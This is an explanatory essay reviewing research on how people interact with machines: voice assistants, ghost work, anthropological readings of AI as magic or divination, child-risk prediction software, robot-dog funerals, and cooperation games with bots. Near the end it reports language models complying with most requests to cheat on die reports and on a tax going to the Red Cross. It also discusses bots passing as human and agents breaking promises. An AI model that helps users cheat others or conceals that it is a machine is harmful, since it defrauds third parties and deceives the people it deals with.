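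The reason is that both systems apparently relied on silence to detect when a person had finished speaking. Such a system can treat a pause in mid-sentence as the end of a turn, and a murmured "uh huh" can make it stop talking and respond. More sophisticated methods existed, but Rudaz and colleagues found them almost entirely absent from commercial products. Better microphones might make matters worse by picking up more of what people say to one another. The copier had detected too little of what its users said and did, whereas a voice assistant can detect every word in the room without detecting whether anyone is talking to it.

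People usually adjust to the machine rather than the other way around. Rudaz and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people learned to speak only during the brief periods when a small robot was listening, and groups simplified and timed their speech to suit the robot Pepper. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026), another video study, shows how people time a conversation so that ChatGPT can take part.

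### Who does the hidden work?

If the adjustment goes smoothly, an observer may credit the machine with a conversation that the people around it kept going. Other work is harder to notice because it happens elsewhere. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) reviews research on "ghost work", the hidden labour, often paid by the piece, that machine learning depends on, and on "patchwork", the extra human work needed to make an AI system function as promised. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, also spend time searching for jobs and managing their payments.

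*Ghostcrafting AI* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) reports on an eight-month study of this kind of online work in Bangladesh. Workers saw it as a route to prestige and a better life. They rented computers in cyber-cafés, copied other people's job advertisements, followed tutorials in languages they barely knew and relied on one another for help. Their wages were exploitative, payment was unreliable, and they received little recognition for their part in building AI. The study shows how people sustain this work, but not how much any particular system's performance depends on it.

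Users can have hidden work to do even when a chatbot helps them. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is an autoethnography, a study of the researcher's own life, that describes three years of using ChatGPT during panic attacks. It found that a chatbot could help prepare a handover to friends, family or professionals but could not complete it. Somebody still had to contact the other person and make sure they understood. A log of the chats alone could miss this work, because much of it happens after the chat ends.

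### Small samples and short-lived products

Close observation takes time, so researchers usually study few people. A single recording can show that a breakdown happens and how it happens, but not how often. Suchman chose novices and difficult tasks, which made trouble more likely. This suited her purpose but would mislead anyone trying to estimate how often copiers confuse people. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of enthusiastic early adopters, acknowledges that its small sample is not representative. It adds that ethnography can record how people explain the effects of using AI but cannot establish with certainty what caused those effects.

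Observers can influence what they observe. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an AI agent called Liv. The researcher built Liv, introduced it to a group of friends, lived alongside it for two months and conducted twelve interviews with members of the group. Few outsiders could have followed the agent so closely, but the friends may have been polite because the interviewer had built it. Video reduces this problem because other researchers can check the recording, but people may behave differently in front of a camera.

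Products also change faster than researchers publish. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* appeared in July 2026, but its data came from April to July 2025, when AI agents were not yet widespread and most participants used chatbots. A finding about what happens when a machine treats every pause as the end of a turn stays useful longer than advice on how to talk to Pepper, which will be of little use once Pepper is gone. Researchers can look for the same trouble in the next product, as Rudaz and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

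## How far does culture shape the encounter?

People who meet a new machine already have ideas about what it might be, and many of those ideas are older than computers. In *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on her discipline's work in this area, the anthropologist Jennifer Cearns (2026) compares how people deal with AI to how they deal with magic, divination and religion.

*Virtually Shamans* likens chatbots to shamans. Such comparisons are easy to make, but they are useful only if they predict something about people's behaviour that we wouldn't have guessed otherwise.

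AI also raises a difficulty that magic and religion don't. In *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* (1992), the British anthropologist Alfred Gell pointed out that anthropologists study religious beliefs on the working assumption that the beliefs are not literally true. This lets them concentrate on what the beliefs do in a society. Researchers can't make the same assumption about an AI system's answers, because some of them are right and researchers can count how many.

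### Magic

Gell thought of magic as the ideal technology, a standard of success that every real technique falls short of. Cearns illustrates this with salt-making in the New Guinea highlands in the late nineteenth century. People burned water plants, filtered the ashes with water and boiled down the brine, reciting spells at several stages. The spells helped to codify technical skill and gave it authority, but did not replace it.

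Skilled work can also seem magical to people who see only the result, an effect that Gell called "the enchantment of technology". His main example was the carved, brightly coloured prow board of canoes from the Trobriand Islands, off eastern New Guinea. Trobrianders sailed these canoes overseas to exchange shell valuables, and they meant the board to dazzle their partners on the shore into offering better shells than they had intended. Gell accepted that the pattern is mildly disturbing, but he knew of no evidence that it could make anyone lose their judgement. He argued that the partners take the dazzle as a sign that the carver, and so the canoe's owner, has powerful magic.

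Gell had felt something similar when he was about eleven, in front of a matchstick model of Salisbury Cathedral. He willingly put a penny in the collecting box, although he had no interest in the cathedral's upkeep and later could not remember the building at all.

Cearns applies the idea to language models, arguing that users are inclined to believe a model that answers with authority when they can't see how it produced the answer. Gell's childhood memory suggests a slightly different prediction. He was impressed because he had handled matches and glue himself and could tell how hard the job must have been. By that reasoning, someone who has struggled to write a program should be more impressed by an AI's code than someone who has never tried. If opacity impresses people, the person who has never tried should be more impressed. An experimenter could test this by showing the same code to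 both groups.

Deference alone is not evidence of enchantment. A user can check a model's arithmetic, and if it is nearly always right, believing it is sensible even for someone who knows little about neural networks. Most of us trust calculators on the same basis. The Trobriand partner, however, had no independent test of the board's power, and if he was unusually generous, people took this as proof that the board had worked. Enchantment would explain only the deference that goes beyond a system's record, for example if people believed the same answer more readily after hearing that it had been very hard to produce. The comparison with the board fits best where no record exists, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband.

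### Divination and children at risk

Diviners answer questions by consulting something other than their own opinion, such as dice, cards or a poisoned fowl. According to an essay from CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, this lets diviners make statements that do not seem to be their own. That could be a relief to anyone who has to make a hard decision they expect someone to resent.

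Cearns compares this to software that a UK local authority used to predict which children were at risk. A private company supplied the program, which combined records about parents from several public agencies. It produced a risk profile for each child, based on factors such as whether a parent had mental health problems or was short of money. The program was meant to warn social workers of mistreatment before it happened.

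In *Safeguarding Data* (Cambridge Journal of Anthropology, 2024), Cearns and Hannah Knox report on fieldwork around such a system in one of the country's poorest boroughs. Council staff believed that data could serve the public good, but they disagreed about what it could do. The data scientists wanted to predict people's behaviour to prevent harm. The social workers resisted the idea that people are predictable, because it implied that people could not change.

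If staff treat such software as a kind of divination, we would expect them to depend on someone who can interpret its output, and to use that output to justify decisions nobody wants to take responsibility for. We would also expect them to remember its successes better than its failures. Ze Hong (2025) argues in *Divination* that people report successful predictions more readily than failed ones, which helps maintain divination's reputation.

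The borough's dispute fits the prediction about interpreters, since staff disagreed over whether the software should inform social workers' decisions or replace them. It does not fit the idea that people defer to software as they would to an oracle, because the social workers argued back. CASTAC adds that people design an algorithm, whereas dice may fall at random. Someone chose to count a parent's debts, and a family could in principle ask that person why.

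Researchers can also compare the predictions with what happened later. In *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), Clayton, Sanders and colleagues describe a test with four English councils. They built models to predict eight outcomes, each at a point where a social worker had to decide whether to step in. One outcome was whether a child would be on a formal protection plan, or subject to stronger measures, within six months of a first contact.

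According to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*, the models missed four out of five children at risk on average, and six out of ten of their warnings were wrong. At these rates, if 100 children in one area were heading for a serious outcome, the models would miss about 80 of them and flag about 20, along with about 30 children who were not. None of the models reached the researchers' target of 65% correct warnings, which was lower than they would recommend for real use.

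Few people who consult a diviner have figures like these to judge by. Michael Sanders had seen more promise in an earlier study of a single borough, but he told Community Care that the evidence had changed his views. Social workers were also doubtful. The researchers polled 129 of them, and only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families who might need early help. About a third thought that nobody should use predictive tools in this work.

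However, the models predicted what the council would do about a child, not whether the child came to harm. If a family gets help in time and the case never escalates, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. "Accuracy" therefore partly measures agreement with the council's later decisions, though models that missed four children in five are probably still poor.

People can also use error rates only if councils and companies publish them. *Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of prediction in children's social care and found that most models came with little information about how often they were wrong. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* cites a count of 53 UK councils using such systems in child and family welfare.

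The London borough of Hackney dropped its system in 2019 because it had not delivered the expected benefits. After the four-council test, Wajid Shafiq, the head of the company that supplied Hackney's system, maintained in *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes for children* that the approach could work. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he could be right, since the test did not cover his company's software. Where nobody publishes error rates, staff have to judge a system by the cases they happen to hear about, and the comparison with divination is a good one again.

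### "Blessed by the algorithm"

In March 2018 Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, posted that a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had told him about having a great day and being "blessed by the algorithm". Lyft uses software to assign jobs, and drivers can't see how it chooses.

The anthropologist Beth Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, collected 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019 that used this phrase, and sorted them by hand into types. Of the tweets that fitted only one type, 33 were about gig work such as driving, 31 were about the success or failure of something a user had posted, and 19 were about recommendations. Another 54 merely stated that somebody was blessed. Only 15 belonged to the type with specifically religious language, such as talk of prayer or altars.

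Singler also looked at how people thought they could win the algorithm's favour. Some implied in their tweets that it takes money or luck. Others suggested prayer, virtue or being chosen, and one accused a successful video-maker of making a deal with the devil. People have given most of the same answers about how to win a god's favour.

If people do think of an algorithm as they would a god, we would expect them to look for conduct that pleases it and to take a good day as a sign of merit. They might also put up with a bad day instead of complaining to the company. The tweets offer some support for the prediction about merit, but they don't show what their writers did next.

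Cearns writes that gig workers "often" describe their dependence on algorithms through religious metaphors. Singler's evidence does not support "often". She says that the phrase was uncommon, and the driver's remark reached her through an executive's tweet, which prompted many of the other tweets in her collection. Many of the tweets were jokes, and people can use religious words without meaning anything religious, as when they say "bless you" after a sneeze.

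Singler argues that jokes and metaphors can still influence belief, because a new religious movement gains legitimacy as more people talk about it online. She points to the Turing Church, a movement whose leading members hope that people will one day build gods with technology. This example shows that some people take the idea seriously, but not that the jokes persuaded anyone. Singler acknowledges that showing the tweets influenced wider discussion would require a much larger study, conducted offline.

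A program that hands out jobs doesn't make predictions that drivers can check, so accuracy is not quite the right test of this comparison. But people can still measure how the program distributes jobs. Drivers could pool their records to see whether waiting near the airport brings in more work, and Lyft could test this directly. Lyft could also change how the program assigns jobs overnight, so a driver who feels cursed can complain to the company.

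### A memorial service for robot dogs

In April 2018 a Buddhist priest named Ōi Bungen held a memorial service for 109 robot dogs at a rural temple in Japan. The dogs were AIBOs, which Sony made from 1999 to 2006. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the dogs standing in rows on an altar covered in white linen, facing the priest and about fifty people. *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (Suzuki, 2015) reports that at an earlier service each dog wore a tag showing where it came from and which family it had belonged to.

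Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits, then walked along the rows with prayer beads to free the spirits from their mechanical bodies. He read a prayer of his own that mentioned the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the invention of dynamite. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra, and two robot dogs assisted.

The service also had a practical purpose. Sony stopped repairing AIBOs in March 2014, according to Discover's *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, and former Sony staff took over the work. One of them, Norimatsu Nobuyuki, founded the repair company A-FUN, whose employees speak of "surgery" and "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to give up a broken dog for parts, so Norimatsu asked Ōi to hold a service for them. Afterwards, A-FUN's staff boxed up the dogs and sent them to be dismantled. Both men strongly denied that money was the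 motive.

Owners dressed their AIBOs and met to watch them play, and many felt that the robot dogs had a personality, a spirit or a heart. Sony's engineers had tried to give the robot what they called *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", which they thought required surprise and charm as well as lifelike movement. They decided that an AIBO should love its owner and listen to the owner's rambling, but sometimes say something nasty back. They also programmed it to grow up in four stages, from infancy to adulthood. They considered letting it die and decided this would be a bad idea in an entertainment robot, though owners came to treat breakdowns as deaths.

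White and Katsuno infer that people can care for a robot as a living thing without deciding that it is alive. Ōi understood the AIBO as a simulation of life, yet he said it had made him feel the truth of the Buddhist teaching that even mountains and rivers have the Buddha-nature, which he had never been able to understand. His prayer refers to the spirit "seemingly" within the machine, White and Katsuno's translation of a Japanese phrase that leaves open whether the spirit is there. Matsunaga, a technology consultant, told them he thinks his possessions have spirit "because I want to think so".

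Priests at Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, installed an android of the bodhisattva Kannon to preach about emptiness. They joked that nothing could teach Buddhism better than a robot with no attachment to its body, and they seemed to enjoy the contradiction. White and Katsuno kept trying to resolve such puzzles in interviews while the priests laughed at them. They concluded that sensing life in a machine is an ability that people develop through play and practice, and need not rest on a firm belief.

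The two main explanations for politeness to computers are mindless habit and belief in a machine's mind. Neither fully accounts for funerals for robot dogs. Nobody organises a funeral mindlessly, and the mourners need not have believed that the dogs had minds. Children playing with dolls do something similar. Japan also has a tradition of memorial services for worn-out sewing needles, which goes back at least to the seventeenth century.

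The study covers the organisers better than the owners. Most of the people whom White and Katsuno quote are priests, engineers, enthusiasts or the founder of the repair company, and A-FUN's staff outnumbered the owners at the services. Discover reports that some of the dogs at a 2015 service had outlived their owners. *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) describes the participants' emotions as genuine. They may well have been, but genuine grief could come from a belief that the dog was alive, from play, or from the memory of a husband who used to look after it. Researchers would have to interview many more owners to distinguish between these.

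### "Animist Japan" and "the fearful West"

A popular explanation of the robot dogs' funerals is that Japanese people are animists, who believe that spirits inhabit objects as well as living things. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, holds that gods can take form in rivers, trees and mountains, and Japanese roboticists often cite this belief to explain their country's interest in robots. This explanation contrasts Japan with a West that fears its machines.

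White and Katsuno agree with scholars who object that this treats Japanese culture as uniform. People in Japan have disagreed about whether objects have spirits since at least the medieval period. Sony aimed the AIBO at male technology enthusiasts in their thirties and was surprised that women in their fifties and older also bought it. Ōi insisted that no other priest would hold a service like his, so it is a poor example of typical practice.

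The stereotype is also useful to people in Japan. In the prayer, Ōi credited a "sensibility particular to Japanese" with the power to save civilisation. A Sony executive has said that the essence of the new aibo, released in 2018, lives on servers that host its "primary deity". Sony may be drawing on an old belief, but it also has a commercial interest in describing the robot this way.

The West also looks less fearful than the contrast suggests. Singler found 181 tweets with the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" and only seven with "cursed by the algorithm". This is weak evidence about fear, because "blessed" is a more common expression on social media than "cursed", but it does show English-speakers treating software as a benevolent power without the influence of Shinto.

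Culture still makes a difference. White and Katsuno respond to the objection by asking how companies design a robot that feels alive and how its owners learn to respond, rather than whether the Japanese are animists. This approach avoids the stereotype without dismissing the owners' feelings as superstition or the result of clever marketing. It also allows for change, as when publicity around the funerals helped persuade Sony to bring the robot back. Discover attributes the funerals partly to Japanese attitudes and partly to general human psychology.

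The reply still leaves open whether people in Japan learn to respond this way more readily than people elsewhere. The studies of one temple and a collection of tweets can't settle that, because neither compares countries. Comparing separate studies doesn't help much either. The Californian and Dutch versions of the politeness experiment, for example, were almost thirty years apart, so their different results may have had nothing to do with the country. A fair comparison would put the same robot in homes in several countries for the same length of time, with owners of similar ages and experience.

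Researchers would also have to be careful with surveys. The Japanese word *kokoro*, which AIBO owners used for what they sensed in their dogs, can mean heart, mind or spirit. Ōi used the word for "consciousness" when talking about Buddha-nature, which he believes mountains have. If more people in Tokyo than in Toronto said that a chatbot was conscious, the two groups might disagree about chatbots, or they might be answering different questions. Behaviour is easier to compare, which is a good reason to have people in several countries play the same cooperation game with a machine, or to test whether the same rude robot makes them equally angry.

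## Do people cooperate with machines or take advantage of them?

Researchers often measure cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or "defect" (act selfishly). *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two cars approaching a stretch of road that a broken-down truck has narrowed. If both drivers slow down, they can pass each other safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down can save time by pushing through, but if both push through, both have to stop.

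In experiments, people play for small sums of money. The table shows the points used in an earlier study, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), where each point was worth two cents.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70 points each | You get 0, they get 100 |
| You defect | You get 100, they get 0 | 30 points each |

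You do better by defecting whatever the other player does, since you get 100 points instead of 70 if they cooperate and 30 instead of 0 if they defect. But if both players defect, they get 30 points each instead of the 70 they would get by cooperating. Someone who defects because they expect the other player to defect is protecting themselves, while someone who expects cooperation and still defects is exploiting the other player.

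In an experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, *Homo cooperans* (2026) found that about two-thirds cooperated in a two-player game for money.

### What a bot does and what people think it is

If people cooperate less with a bot than with a person, the reason could be how the bot plays or that they know it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) separated these explanations in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Each of their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a single partner, either another person or a bot that ran a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told roughly half of the participants that a human partner was a bot or that a bot was human, and told the rest the truth.

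Because the researchers varied the partner and the label independently, they could measure the effect of each while keeping the other the same.

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while the bots kept it steady by rewarding cooperation, forgiving some lapses and punishing prolonged defection. But participants cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one, and disclosure lowered cooperation with a bot by about ten percentage points. A bot that passed as human therefore received more cooperation than a real person, while a disclosed bot received less until cooperation between people had fallen to the same level.

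The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when the researchers accounted for the partner's earlier moves. People therefore seem to have been less willing to return a bot's cooperation, rather than hostile from the start.

These early rounds best separate the effect of the label from the effect of the bot's play, because S++ adapts to its partner. If the label makes a person defect, the bot soon plays differently too, so part of the ten-point drop may come from each side reacting to the other.

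### Do people expect machines to defect?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues could not tell whether their participants were protecting themselves or exploiting the bot. In a 2021 study, Karpus and colleagues asked American participants to make their own choice and predict their partner's. Each participant played one round and knew whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

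In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. Almost as many expected an AI to cooperate (52%) as expected a person to (59%). Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. The evidence from this game alone is fairly weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and the overall result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test.

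The Trust game gave a much clearer result. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100, which leaves the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so cooperating in return carries no risk of being exploited. When the first player was a person, 75% of second players chose the equal split, but only 34% did when it was an AI.

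The researchers also designed a game in which the partner takes a risk that cannot earn it anything extra. Among participants who benefited from this kindness, 43% repaid the partner when it was a person and 22% when it was an AI. Those who took advantage of an AI felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a person.

A wish to beat the machine does not explain these results. In another game, Stag Hunt, a player can beat a cooperative partner by defecting, but earns less than by cooperating. People cooperated nearly as often with an AI (80%) as with a person (86%), and the difference was not significant.

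There is some evidence of the same behaviour on roads. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which drivers denied the right of way at junctions to autonomous vehicles more often than to human drivers. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 study, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that autonomous cars will cause jams if nobody lets them join the traffic.

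### Japan and the United States

For their 2025 paper, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game with translated instructions and similar payments. They compared their results with the American results from the earlier study. For the trust game, the table shows the second player's choice.

| Game and country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
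|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Trust game, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |

The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though possibly less, and they concluded that the effect is absent there. It would be safer to conclude that the effect is smaller, because Japanese participants still cooperated ten points less with the AI in the Trust game, a gap that could be real or due to chance in a sample of this size. The evidence that the two countries differ is strong in the Trust game and weak in the prisoner's dilemma.

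People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. Guilt may have restrained the others in Japan, but only people who exploited the AI rated their guilt, and they did so afterward. The study also can't show whether religion plays a part, because "culture" here just means the country where someone lives. The paper cites a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan saw robots less positively than people in countries such as the United States and France, so a general fondness for robots is not an obvious explanation for the Japanese results.

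### Why would people cooperate less with a machine?

People tend to cooperate less with partners they assume to be machines, which Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) call the "machine penalty" in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. One explanation is that exploiting a machine harms no one. A machine has no use for money, so keeping all of it may be a sensible choice rather than a prejudice.

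von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested this by varying who received the machine's winnings. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves. They made the less selfish choice about 30% of the time when the partner was a person. With a machine partner they did so about 24% of the time if another person would get the money, 13% if the machine kept it, and 9% if nobody got it. So most of the penalty disappeared when there was a person to lose out.

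This result casts doubt on much of the earlier research. Von Schenk and colleagues examined the instructions for 160 experiments and found that 132 did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings. When participants in the new experiment were not told, they shared about as little as when the machine kept the money. The researchers conclude that people who don't know where the money goes tend to believe whatever suits them.

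The absence of a victim is probably only part of the explanation, because a small gap remained even when a person would receive the machine's money. In a repeat of the Trust game, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. People still exploited it, though an institution is harder to feel sorry for than a person.

Another explanation is that people feel no shame in front of a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes research by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine. Shame explains this cheating better than it explains behavior in the Trust game, where the human partners were anonymous and could not identify who had taken their money. Guilt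 seems more likely there, since people can feel guilty without anyone knowing what they did.

A lack of retaliation does not seem to fully explain why people exploit machines. It might play a part, since a driver who pushes in front of a driverless car will not get an angry look. But in the single-round games, human partners could not retaliate either, and people still cooperated less with machines. In the 50-round game, the bots punished prolonged defection, and people still cooperated less when they knew they were playing with a bot.

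Karpus and colleagues suggest a further reason why people expect machines to cooperate but do not feel obliged to cooperate themselves. When a person cooperates, we assume that they considered acting selfishly and decided against it, which seems to deserve something in return. If people think that a machine is only following its program, they may see no sacrifice to reciprocate.

### Rewards and punishments

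Designers have tried to reduce the machine penalty by making machines look more human, for example by giving robots eyes or emotional expressions. According to Makovi and colleagues, this has not worked very well. In an experiment with nearly 2,000 people, they tried changing the rules of the game instead.

Participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, they decided how many of their tokens to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to the person who contributed it, so each player gained by keeping their own tokens and sharing what the others put in. The researchers told some groups that the other three members were machines, but all the players were people, so any difference between the groups had to come from that belief.

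Without rewards or punishments, people who thought their partners were machines contributed about three tokens less per round than people who thought their partners were human. Contributions rose in both kinds of group when players could pay to reward one another, and also when they could pay to punish one another, but the gap remained in each case. When players had both options, the researchers no longer found a gap.

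The threat of punishment did not close the gap by itself, which suggests that people don't exploit machines only because they have no retaliation to fear. Makovi and colleagues suggest that rewards encourage people to test supposed machines by giving a little less to see whether the rewards continue, and that the threat of punishment discourages this. They had not predicted this pattern and call their explanation exploratory.

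With both rewards and punishments, participants gave about 1.8 more tokens to supposed machines and about one fewer to people than with either alone, and both changes helped close the gap. The decrease towards people could be due to chance, but designers should check that such a scheme raises cooperation with machines without lowering it between people.

### Partners that can talk

Language models can negotiate before a game, which most earlier bots could not. Wang and colleagues had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages each round. Participants knew whether each partner was a person or an AI agent. The researchers instructed some agents to be selfish, some to help their partner and others to be "fair", which meant balancing both players' interests while slightly favouring their own.

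People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the selfish agents. They also cooperated less with the helpful agents, which almost always cooperated, and this agrees with the earlier finding that people exploit a machine they expect to cooperate. Participants still broke more promises to the fair agents than to people, so some of the penalty remained.

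Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agents did. But the fair agents also agreed to cooperate with their partners more often than the other agents did, and the experiment did not vary promise-breaking by itself, so the result does not show that breaking promises made people cooperate more.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play several matches of the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. Each match lasted an unpredictable number of rounds with the same partner. People who played with the language model GPT-5.2 and could not chat with it cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before each match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference. People who chatted before every round cooperated about eight percentage points more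 with the AI than with another person, although this difference had faded by the last three matches.

The experiment can't show whether conversation removes the machine penalty. It had no group of people who played with other people without chatting, so we don't know whether there was a penalty to remove. The AI also played differently from a person. It nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, which could have made up for some remaining reluctance to cooperate with a machine. Misinforming some participants about whether their partner was a person or a machine, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did, would help to show whether it did. *Experimental Exploration* (2025) varied the label on language-model partners and found that it affected cooperation, but only 30 people took part.

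People exploited Wang's helpful agents but did not exploit GPT-5.2 much, although it was also very cooperative. This may be because GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating with people who defected, and participants had to continue the match with it. Wang's participants changed partners every round and could defect against a helpful agent without consequences. If this explains the difference, retaliation matters more than the single-round games suggest, and people are more likely to exploit a machine that never retaliates.

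### Cheating through a machine

People can also use a machine to take advantage of somebody else. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this by showing participants ten die rolls and asking them to report the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

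| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A machine, by rule | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, by example | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine, by goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

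Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly each method makes people ask for a lie. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a two should be reported as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it and avoid thinking of themselves as a liar.

The researchers had not expected people to be less honest when they wrote rules, because a false rule is as explicit as a false report. Handing over the task may make lying easier even when the instructions are clear. The figure for goals is harder to interpret than the others. The researchers counted every setting except full accuracy as cheating, and some participants may not have realised that a setting near the middle would produce false reports. However, the results were similar when the researchers relabelled the dial.

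In another experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a person and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from the model than from the person. But people instructed to cheat as much as possible often refused, although they would have earned money by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

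The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which a tax on participants' earnings went to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, people complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully. The machines complied with about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

All four models are now out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But newer models do not necessarily respond better to reminders to be honest, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best. The most effective measure for all four was a sentence at the end of the participant's instructions that explicitly prohibited misreporting the die rolls. Such prohibitions are hard to write in practice because somebody has to anticipate each form of cheating. The findings about people should last longer, because a company can offer a "profit" setting with any model.

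After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend that people always have that option, and that designers avoid controls that let users claim ignorance of what the machine will do.

### Should people know that they are dealing with a machine?

A company could avoid the machine penalty by letting its bot pass as a person. In the 50-round game, this would have raised cooperation by about ten percentage points. Participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the deception might have benefited the people deceived. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried honesty. They told 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people did better if they treated it like a human, but this made almost no difference.

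Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think the people who deal with bots should decide whether such deception is acceptable. But asking people to consent to a particular deception would reveal it, so they would have to agree in advance on when bots may pass as human. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen so that the jury cannot see who is playing. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a screen makes hiring fairer as well as more efficient, whereas hiding that a bot is a bot may be disrespectful to the people it deals with. Another difference is that the jury can see the screen, while someone on the phone to a hidden bot has no sign that anything is hidden.

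The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hopes people will have a "right to know" they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Such a right would cover many cases in which cooperation doesn't benefit both sides. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma gain if they cooperate, but a car buyer who is accommodating when haggling with a seller's bot loses money. Knowing that the seller is using a bot protects buyers who bargain harder with bots than with people.

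Karpus and colleagues warn that if people can't tell whether a partner is a human or a hidden bot, they may start to exploit humans too. The short-term evidence is more reassuring. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people became less trusting and cooperative when they knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. The experiments may have been too short, though, for a habit of suspicion to develop.

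Honesty and cooperation may conflict less with language models. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment without telling participants whether their partners were people or machines, and the main results did not change. The fair agents did about as well as people in both versions, so there would have been little benefit in hiding that they were machines.

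## How do anger and fear work between people and machines?

People enforce many of their rules with anger. A driver who pushes in front of someone risks a blast of the horn, and that risk makes other drivers wait their turn. An angry person shows that someone has broken a rule and presses the offender to back down, apologise or make amends. Fear draws attention to a threat and prepares the body to avoid it. An angry or frightened face also warns bystanders that something nearby may be dangerous. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, suggest that this may be why people notice these emotions so quickly.

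Anger works partly by making the offender fear what the angry person will do next. But shouting at a driverless car will not frighten it, and people might not care if the car shouted at them.

### Do angry messages spread further?

The best-known evidence comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), a study of 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets. On gun control and climate change, these words increased sharing more among people who shared the writer's politics than among people with opposing politics.

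The result does not prove that anger spreads. Expressions of anger were associated with more sharing of tweets about climate change but less sharing of tweets about same-sex marriage. The tweets about same-sex marriage were mostly celebratory, and each positive moral-emotional word in them was associated with nearly twice as many retweets, while each negative one was associated with 13% fewer.

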